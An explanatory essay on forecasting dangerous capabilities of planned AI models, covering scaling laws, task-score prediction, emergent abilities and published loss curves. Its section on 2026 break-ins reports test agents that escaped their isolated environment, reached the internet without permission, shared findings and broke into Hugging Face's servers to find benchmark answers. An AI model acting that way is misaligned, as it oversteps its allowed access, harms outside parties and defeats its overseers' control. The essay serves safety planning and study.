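# Forecasting Dangerous Capabilities in AI Models Before They Are Built and Released

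## What a capability forecast is and which decisions depend on it

A capability forecast is an estimate of what an AI model will be able to do, made before the model is finished. The forecasts that matter most for safety cover capabilities of concern, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human guidance. The model being forecast, called the planned model, may be months away from training or already in training. Developers, the companies that build these models, want forecasts because some precautions take too long to prepare if work on them starts only after the model is finished. Regulators increasingly want to see these forecasts too.

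*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation (escaping the developer's computers, earning money and running copies elsewhere). The paper is concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do (its propensity). Capability forecasts deal with what a model can do. A model that could break into a network might never try, although several models did try in the summer of 2026.

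An evaluation, by contrast, is a test of a model that exists. Testers set the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and count how many it completes. The count can mislead, usually by being too low, because testers may miss the prompt, tools or extra training that would bring out the most the model can do. Researchers call the search for these elicitation. A forecaster has no finished model to test, so they have to reason from smaller models, older models and the training plan. Forecasts usually predict a score on an evaluation, so they include the evaluation's errors as well as their own. A developer could predict a score exactly and still underrate the danger if the test was too easy or the elicitation too weak.

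### From training plan to release

A frontier model is one near or beyond the most capable in existence. Before training one, the developer decides on its size, its data and its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations the training will take. Better methods get more out of each operation, so forecasters also use effective compute, which is how much compute older training methods would need for the same result. A careful plan also covers data provenance, the record of where the training data came from and how the developer selected, filtered or generated it. Forecasters can use this plan to make a first forecast before training begins.

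Next, in pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. The loss is its average error on text it has not seen, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Loss falls so regularly as models grow that developers can predict it from small runs, using fitted formulas called scaling laws. During pretraining, they can compare the actual loss with the predicted one, test unfinished versions of the model and revise the forecast.

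Post-training is the later stages of training, which shape what the pretrained model can and will do. The most important of these for forecasting is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. New abilities can appear at this stage, so a forecast that covers only pretraining is provisional.

Testing, internal use and release follow, though they overlap. Developers test models that are still in training, and their staff use models to write code or run experiments well before customers can. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued for this reason in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments need to intervene throughout a model's life, including during development. There is still something to forecast months after a model goes on sale, because users find new ways to prompt it and developers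 connect it to new tools, which can change what it is able to do.

### The decisions that need a forecast

The earliest decision is whether to start the training run. Shevlane and colleagues argued that a developer should delay a scheduled run, or pause one in progress, if weaker models produce sufficiently worrying results. Less drastic options are to study why the worrying ability arose, change the data or the training tasks, or train a smaller model. A company that treats its schedule as fixed can't do any of these, so Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to have other projects ready for the idle computers and to avoid firm promises to customers or investors about launch dates.

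Decisions about how to secure a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, also depend on the forecast. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the safeguards that the developer runs around it. Security therefore has to match the model's ability as soon as the weights contain that ability, well before release.

Developers must set aside staff and computing power in advance to protect against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring its models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored workloads. A developer who learns of a dangerous capability only at the final test has to find these resources at once.

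The developer also has to decide whom to tell. When OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra in August 2026, a White House official said the company had voluntarily informed the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Outside testers also need notice, and some laws now require developers to notify regulators.

These decisions require different degrees of confidence. A 10 percent chance that the planned model will be able to attack well-defended networks may be enough to justify ordering better security but not canceling the training run. A warning that the model "might be dangerous" is too vague to show which of these steps is justified.

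### What a usable forecast contains

A well-formed forecast names a capability, a threshold, the conditions of use, a date and a probability. A threshold is a defined level of capability at which a developer must add protections or stop. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the wording for the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Two people could disagree about what counts as "many" or "hardened", but they could at least refer to the same evidence.

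The conditions of use are the easiest part of a forecast to leave out. They include the model's tools, how long it may reason, whether it works alone and which safeguards are switched on. The Astra test scores in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) came from a configuration with special access for security work, which ordinary users would not get, so predicting those scores would have been a different forecast from predicting what the ordinary version could do.

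The date has to refer to a stage of development, because the end of training, first internal use and public release may be far apart. One forecast with all five parts would be a 30 percent chance that the planned model, with tools for running code and no safeguards, will meet the Critical cyber threshold by the end of reinforcement learning on 1 March.

Public statements have been less precise than this. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level in biology. That sentence specifies a capability and a threshold, but it gives only "upcoming" as a date and "expect" as a probability. OpenAI's statement about Astra on 7 August 2026, that it could not rule out Critical capability, is vaguer still, because it fits a 5 percent chance as well as a 90 percent one. The statement worked as a trigger for precautions,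 but nobody can score it afterwards as right or wrong.

Forecasts need to be scored because a probability means little until someone checks it against a record of outcomes. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the standard, called calibration, with weather forecasts. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster predicts a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains 70 percent of the time. The paper discusses calibration for predictions by AI models, but the same test works for people. The test needs many forecasts, though, and there are few frontier models. A good forecast may also lead the developer to change the plan, so that the model in question is never built. Forecasters can address this by stating the probability on the assumption that the developer follows a particular plan.

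Developers can also use past errors to decide how wide a safety margin to keep between an estimate and a threshold. If earlier forecasts typically missed by ten points on some test, a model predicted to score 45 could easily exceed a threshold of 50.

### Early warnings, and a proposal to forecast

Hendrycks and colleagues also warned early on that models can gain abilities unexpectedly. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, became able to do arithmetic as it grew, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. Users of another model discovered only after its release that adding the phrase "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request markedly improved its pictures. The paper urged large research groups to screen their models for hazardous abilities that nobody had yet observed, and it listed extrapolating future capabilities as a research problem.

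A year later, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argued that a model's loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. On three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the model's weights) answered correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion version managed 8 percent and the 175-billion version 80 percent. On a broad test of knowledge and language where guessing would earn 25 percent, DeepMind's Gopher stayed under 30 percent at every size below 6 billion parameters and reached 60 percent at 280 billion. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, in which seasonal averages are easier to predict than a given day.

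Suppose a forecaster had taken the first two addition results and assumed that accuracy would keep rising by the same amount with each doubling in model size. The 8 percent result gave some warning, but this simple extrapolation would have put the largest model's accuracy at about a third, more than 45 percentage points too low.

Ganguli and colleagues raised another problem, which extrapolating a curve can't solve. These models accept any input, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody asks for it. *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game, used a version of GPT-3 adapted for role-playing, and players found inputs that got the model to discuss any topic. Forecasters can only predict results on tests that somebody has thought to write.

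By 2023, researchers had moved from warnings to proposals. Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to assume that the next generation of leading models could have dangerous capabilities, and suggested assessing risks before training, a practice they called nascent. Shevlane and colleagues proposed a more specific procedure, in which a developer about to start a large training run should evaluate weaker models and try to forecast the planned run's results from them. The weaker models come from earlier runs and from experiments leading up to the new one. A model that stands in for the planned one is called a proxy model. It can be a reference model, which already exists and has been assessed, or a scaled-down model, which is small and trained with the planned model's recipe. The forecast informs a decision about the run, and testers repeat the evaluations at regular intervals during training.

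The proposal is appealing partly because proxy models may show precursor capabilities, which are lesser abilities that people expect to appear before the dangerous one. For example, writing an exploit for a known software flaw is a plausible precursor to finding and exploiting unknown flaws. But the proposal is only a paragraph long, and it doesn't explain how to predict a strong model's score from a weak model's, which the approach depends on.

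### The break-ins during testing in 2026

Thorough testing before release cannot fully replace forecasting, because a model can cause harm without ever being released. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model that the company never intended to release, so a safety check tied to release would never have applied to it.

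The trouble began in training, when an agent (a copy of a model working on a task with tools) left a note for other agents in a shared software store on 12 May. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July OpenAI repaired the damaged store and resumed its cybersecurity tests.

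One of those tests, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, of which OpenAI's models had never solved 198. Agents stuck on the hard ones looked for answers elsewhere, shared what they found, and by 11 July were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July. The testing was itself a dangerous use of the models, and OpenAI had done it without the full safeguards of its public products because the tests were meant to find out what the models could do and which safeguards a release would need.

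A better capability forecast would not have been enough to prevent this. OpenAI blamed the models' misaligned behaviour and gaps in its own monitoring. It already knew that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale, had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but it had not used that knowledge to decide how to run its tests. The case also shows why forecasters need to consider the conditions in which models will be used. The agents pooled their discoveries and, by OpenAI's account, achieved far more together than any could have alone, so an estimate for one agent working by itself would have been too low.

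The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) describes breaches at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. By mid-August, every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic, however, maintained that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

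Astra, which took no part in the Hugging Face break-in, is a clearer example of the timing problem. OpenAI had only a few days of test results when it concluded, on the night of 6 August, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and a significant number of those workloads were still paused on 18 August. A large reinforcement learning run for future versions, on hold since the aftermath of the break-in, restarted on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. The engineering took weeks, and a sound forecast in the spring would have let OpenAI do much of it before it had a model that capable running on its own computers.

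## Predicting a planned model's loss from smaller training runs

A forecast of Astra's abilities in the spring of 2026 could have started with its loss, the quantity that developers predict best from a training plan.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss on a test text. For each token, the model assigns a probability based on the preceding text, and the token's score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A token to which the model gave a 90 percent chance scores 0.11, one at 50 percent scores 0.69, and one at 1 percent scores 4.6. The loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average score across all tokens. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

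The two largest American developers both treat loss as a guide to what a model will be able to do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes a language model as a compressor, since anyone who can predict a text well can store it in less space. He thinks most other training methods harness an intelligence that comes from this simple process. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He and Pachocki disagree mainly about whether limits on AI development should be based on loss.

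### Fitting the curve

The developer first trains a series of scaled-down models, each with more compute than the last. They all share the planned model's mixture of data, its design and its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Model size and the amount of training text grow together by a fixed rule. Each run also has to finish, because training adjusts the weights in ever smaller steps towards the end, and the loss drops noticeably as it does. The developer then measures every model's loss on the same unseen text and fits this formula to the results:

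L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

C is the training compute, and L(C) is the loss of a model trained with it. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A is the loss above the floor at one unit of compute, and the exponent a sets how fast the loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows. If a is 0.1, ten times as much compute leaves 79 percent of the loss above the floor, and halving it takes about a thousand times as much compute. To forecast the planned model's loss, the developer substitutes that model's compute for C.

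Kaplan was also lead author on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the paper that made such formulas standard. Its charts, which the programming podcast CoRecursive reproduces, show loss falling as a power law in compute, data and parameters.

Suppose a scaled-down model reaches a loss of 2.70 with 1 unit of compute, another reaches 2.33 with 100 units, and the planned model will use 10,000. If the floor is 1.70, the loss above the floor fell from 1.00 to 0.63. Another hundredfold increase in compute should multiply it by 0.63 again, to 0.40, for a predicted loss of 2.10. If the floor is zero, the whole loss shrinks by the same proportion each time, so the predicted loss is 2.33 × 2.33/2.70, or 2.01.

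| Assumed floor E | A | a | Predicted loss at 10,000 units | Predicted loss at 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.70 | 0.032 | 2.01 | 1.74 |
| 1.70 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 2.10 | 1.95 |
| 1.90 | 0.80 | 0.135 | 2.13 | 2.02 |

All three curves pass exactly through both measurements. The formula has three unknowns, so two runs aren't enough to choose between them. The 0.12 gap in predicted loss matters because, if the floor is 1.70, reaching a loss of 2.01 would take more than ten times the planned compute. The gap grows with the length of the extrapolation, to almost 0.3 at a million units.

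A third run is of limited help in choosing between the three curves. At 10 units they give losses of 2.508, 2.494 and 2.487, so the forecaster would have to measure loss to within a few thousandths, and chance differences between runs could easily hide which curve is right. At 1,000 units they give 2.16, 2.20 and 2.22, which are easier to tell apart, but that run takes a tenth of the compute of the planned one. It is more practical to train many small models over a wide range of compute and report the prediction from every curve that fits the results reasonably well. It also helps to predict the loss of the largest small run from the others and check how far off the prediction is.

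Researchers fitting real data have also disagreed about the floor. The 2020 paper's basic formulas had none. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated it at 1.69 for their text. Two years later, in *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the data points from one of that paper's charts, refitted the same kind of formula and got about 1.82.

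The method also assumes that only compute changes between the small runs and the large one. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much other changes matter. They took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 operations. At that scale, the newer data improved the models' abilities as much as using 12 times more compute, and the newer model designs and training methods improved them as much as using 3.7 times more. A curve fitted to runs on old data would therefore underestimate a planned model that uses better data. A developer that changes the dataset after finishing the small runs should repeat at least some of them.

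### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known success of this method is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula above, including the floor, to smaller models trained in the same way, the largest of which used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from the run. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction.

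That is an impressive extrapolation, by a factor of 10,000 compared with only 100 in the worked example above. But it is one forecast for one model, and a company is more likely to publish a forecast that came true than one that failed. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the exercise, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, data and training compute secret, and its chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

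OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's programming ability. Before training finished, it recorded a prediction of how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the one whose results OpenAI published, was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

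OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities were hard to predict, giving the example of a test called Hindsight Neglect. The test describes a bet and its outcome and asks whether taking the bet was the right decision. The correct answer depends on the odds, since a good bet can lose. Earlier language models tended to judge by the outcome instead, and larger ones did so more. GPT-4 got almost every question right, although extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a poor score.

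### The losses OpenAI published in 2026

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. The series covers 13 models, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI measured each model's loss after pretraining only, on a fixed set of unseen text that again came from its own codebase.

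Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2's loss was only a little lower than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, gives losses of 0.904 for both GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1; 0.876 for GPT-4.5; 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026; and 0.732 for an unreleased model. The fall from 0.904 to 0.761 means that the typical probability (the geometric mean) the models gave to the correct next token rose from 40 to 47 percent.

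A few abilities can be placed on this scale. The first models that reason at length before answering appeared at a loss of about 0.90, with no real drop, because that ability came from post-training. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4o scores 127 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If so, that ability appeared at a loss of about 0.76.

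All of this was worked out after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who commented on the chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He says, "I don't know what those capabilities will be," and that developers may not be testing for them today. He is more specific about oversight, where he expects the main current ways of auditing models to get worse and models to become more aware that they are being evaluated or trained. His range includes the loss at which perplexity is 2, but there is no known reason for new abilities to cluster at that round number. Pachocki has unusually good information, and a safety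 team could reasonably write new tests because of his warning, but he names no capability of concern and gives no date.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If loss kept falling at the faster rate from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI's models would enter the range in February 2027 and fall below it by the end of March. At the slower rate, they would enter it in the spring of 2028 and take almost another year to cross it.

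So the date depends almost entirely on why loss started falling faster. gw argues that OpenAI was catching up, and that after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, it fixed its problems and applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power within a few months. gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. A one-off catch-up wouldn't continue at the same pace, so extrapolating from it would give dates that are too early. gw treats catch-up as the default explanation rather than an established fact, which seems sensible for a company that had visibly neglected pretraining.

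Measurement problems could also have distorted the curve. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI admits that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for that. The newer tokenizer generally cuts text into fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o's loss would look too high next to GPT-4's, and the early part of the curve would look too flat. Later models may also have trained on more code, in which case their loss on OpenAI's codebase would fall faster than their loss on other text.

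The chart's horizontal axis shows dates, though Raschka would have preferred training compute. Without compute, nobody outside OpenAI can fit the scaling law to these points. The chart also gives only the losses the models reached, without earlier predictions, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI's forecasts have stayed as accurate as the one for GPT-4.

### Anthropic's curve and the problem of comparison

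Kaplan responded on 4 December 2026 with Anthropic's own series of losses. According to 机器之心, the series starts at 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279. The loss was 0.250 for Fable 5 in June 2026 and is 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Three unreleased models from August, September and November had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. The November model is the strongest that Anthropic uses internally.

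The loss of Anthropic's models has also been falling faster lately. It fell by 0.034 in the almost two years from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.025 in the seven months from Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the November internal model. This comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because the chart dates released models from when customers get them but internal models from when they first exist. Anthropic had an internal model in August with almost exactly the same loss as Fable 5.2, so forecasters who track only released models see each loss late.

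This progress didn't depend on enormous training runs. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan holds that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains in ability. Even with a good estimate of the planned model's compute, an outside forecaster will predict its loss poorly without knowing how much the training recipe has improved since the runs used to fit the curve.

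*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports, from Kaplan's article, that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Only the shapes of the two curves can therefore be compared, and the figures 0.237 and 0.761 don't show that Anthropic's models are three times better at predicting text.

Loss is measured per token, and the two companies' tokenizers produce tokens of different lengths. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, because once a model has seen the first half of a long word, the second half is often obvious. This lowers the average loss without making the model any better at predicting text. But for tokenizers alone to explain the gap, Anthropic's would have to produce more than three times as many tokens from the same text. That seems unlikely,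 so much of the gap probably comes from differences in the texts themselves. Code full of repeated patterns, for example, is easier to predict than a novel.

Correcting for the tokenizer is simple. A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithms add up to a total that depends far less on where the cuts fall. Multiplying the loss by the number of tokens recovers this total. Dividing by the text's length in bytes (an ordinary English letter takes one byte) then gives a figure that doesn't use tokens as its unit. The usual form is in bits per byte:

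bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Suppose one company's tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.80 per token. Another company's tokenizer cuts the same passage into 400 tokens and its model has a loss of 0.50 per token. The two models predict the passage equally well, even though the second has a much lower loss per token, because each has a total loss of 200 nats, or 0.29 bits per byte. OpenAI's chart for the GPT-4 forecast used bits per word, which deals with the problem in a similar way. OpenAI employees quickly replied to objections like Davidmanheim's that the adjustment isn't hard.

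Measuring loss per byte doesn't correct for differences between the test texts, however. Both companies would have to test their models on the same text, and neither could have trained on it. They would also need to present it in the same format, since an unfamiliar format can raise a model's loss. Even then, the text might resemble one company's training data more than the other's. Because their models had trained on different datasets, Patel and Han compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, even though this made the results noisier.

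Some evidence suggests that the choice of text matters less than one might fear. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studies models whose weights anyone can download. It estimates how abilities change over time among models with equal loss, and the estimate was about the same whether the test text was code, web pages or a mix of pretraining data. That result concerns a trend across many models, and a ranking of two particular models could still depend on the text. Outsiders can't run the same test on Claude or GPT models without the companies' help, because it requires probabilities from the model as it was after pretraining, and customers normally get only the finished product.

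## From predicted loss to predicted abilities

If OpenAI had forecast Astra's loss exactly, it still wouldn't have known whether the model could break into a hardened network. Loss is an average over every token in a test text, and most tokens, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a long word, have little to do with any dangerous ability. Two models can reach the same average by being good at different things. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the usual way of predicting task scores from loss: that average loss alone determines a model's score on every task, and that the score follows an S-shaped curve as loss falls. Each assumption holds for some tasks but not others.

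### Predicting accuracy in two steps

Forecasters can get closer to predicting abilities by measuring loss on the task itself. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this loss to predict the scores of two open models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained 16 scaled-down models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using less than 1 percent of the two large models' combined compute.

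The first step predicts the task loss, which is how improbable the model finds the correct answers, per byte of text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other values come from the small runs. This is the earlier formula for loss, with compute split into model size and data. The split matters because developers often train a model on far more text than is most efficient for its size, which can't be determined from total compute.

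The second step turns task loss into accuracy:

Acc(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is roughly the score from guessing, a is the most a model can gain over that, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the rise, and k sets how steep the rise is.

On four of the eight benchmarks, the predictions for both large models were within 2 percentage points of their actual accuracy. The average error across all eight was about 4 points. When Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict accuracy from model size and data in a single step, the average error was over 30 points.

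Both steps introduced error. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the first step predicted losses that were 13 and 16 percent too high, so the final accuracy predictions were too low. The effect of such an error depends on where the model falls on the S-curve. If a is 75 points and k is 10, an error of 0.05 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by about 9 points in the middle of the rise, but by only 3 or 4 points nine-tenths of the way up. Forecasts are therefore least reliable when an ability is improving quickly, which is when safety teams most need them.

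Another problem is that whether a model gets a question right also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2 percent and the most tempting wrong answer 1 percent. After more training, the figures are 4 and 5 percent. The loss on the right answer has fallen, but the model now gets the question wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in five families of models. On a harder set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90 percent of the questions. Only 40 percent had such a strong correlation when the right answer's probability was compared with those of the listed alternatives. Marking each answer right or wrong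 weakened the relationship further. Bhagia and colleagues tried to fix this by including the wrong answers in the task loss, but their predictions got worse on several benchmarks.

Researchers also disagree about whether the middle step is needed. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes fitting accuracy directly to compute. But the two-step method can predict average scores very accurately. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) applied it to 17 tasks separately, combined the results, and predicted an overall score of 0.3837 for a model that scored 0.3865. Errors on individual tasks can cancel out in an overall score. This is fine for choosing between training recipes, but it could mislead a safety team that cares about just one of the tasks.

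### Tasks with many steps

Answering a multiple-choice question takes one decision, but an attacker breaking into a network has to find a way in, gain more privileges, move between machines and avoid detection. A mistake at any point can end the attempt. If a task has n steps and a model completes each one with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the whole task with probability p^n.

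| Success per step | Ten-step task | Thirty-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |

Steady improvement on each step looks like a sudden leap on the whole task, and the leap comes later for longer tasks. Small forecasting errors also compound across steps. If a forecaster predicts 93 percent success per step and the true rate is 96 percent, the forecast for a ten-step task will be 48 percent, while the actual rate will be 66 percent.

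The steps of a real task differ in difficulty and depend on one another. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent might have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. If so, the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues at METR had found a larger gap in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), with the tasks at 80 percent only a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

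Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such data can't settle the question. If some tasks are easy and others hard, each with its own constant failure rate, the agent will fail the hard ones early, and the attempts that last longest will mostly be at easy tasks. The failure rate then appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models carried out either a short series of steps or one twice as long. The models were less accurate on the same first steps when the series was longer. Multiplying success rates from short tests would therefore overestimate success on long tasks of this kind. But this method also leaves out an agent's ability to notice and fix mistakes, which would make the estimate too low.

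### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. According to the paper, nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the jumps come mostly from the scoring. If an answer counts only when every token is right, a smooth gain per token produces a sharp rise in the score, as in the table above but with tokens in place of steps. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how far GPT-3's wrong answers in arithmetic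 were from the right ones, performance improved smoothly with size. Small tests can also hide an ability, since a model that solves one problem in a thousand will score zero on a hundred-problem test about nine times out of ten. When they gave the models many more problems, even the small models did better than chance.

The three-digit addition results from Ganguli and colleagues look less abrupt when measured per digit. The scores rose from under 1 percent to 8 percent and then to 80 percent. If each answer has three equally difficult digits, the success rate per digit rose from under 22 percent to 43 percent and then to 93 percent. That is still a large improvement, but the earlier models no longer look almost unable to add.

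The scoring method doesn't explain every jump, however. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that performance on two broad exams began to rise only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level, even when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right and wrong answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the statistic that the mirage paper used to detect jumps. If four models of increasing size scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the result would fall below the statistic's threshold for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump.

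Chance also affects which abilities a model develops. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in their random starting conditions. On a test of adding longer numbers, their results fell into two clusters, even with a continuous measure of error. A developer that trains only one scaled-down model of each size could get a result from either cluster and mistake a chance difference between sizes for a trend.

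All-or-nothing scoring probably explains many of the reported jumps, and a smaller number are probably real. Whether a jump is real matters less for safety than the dispute suggests. An attacker gains little from a weapon design that is 90 percent correct if the missing part is essential, so the all-or-nothing score is often the right measure of danger, although a break-in that fails at its last step may still expose private data. If whole-task success rises from 11 to 60 percent in one generation of models, the developer has to prepare for that rise whether or not the underlying skill improved smoothly.

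Attackers can also try again. With an 11 percent chance per attempt, ten independent attempts would give a 69 percent chance of at least one success. But repeated attempts aren't independent. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. Retrying therefore helps less than the 69 percent figure suggests, because a model that fails a task once will often keep failing it.

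The dispute matters more for choosing what to measure. If the skill behind a jump in scores improves smoothly, a forecaster can track the probability of the right answer or the number of steps completed and get a warning while the overall score is still zero. If the skill itself improves suddenly, those measures may also stay flat until the jump.

### How often benchmark scores follow a predictable trend

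Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how common predictable trends are. They went back to an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had related the loss of many models to their scores on 46 tasks. After a simple mathematical transformation of the loss, 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent, showed steady improvement close to a straight line. The other 28 went wrong in several ways:

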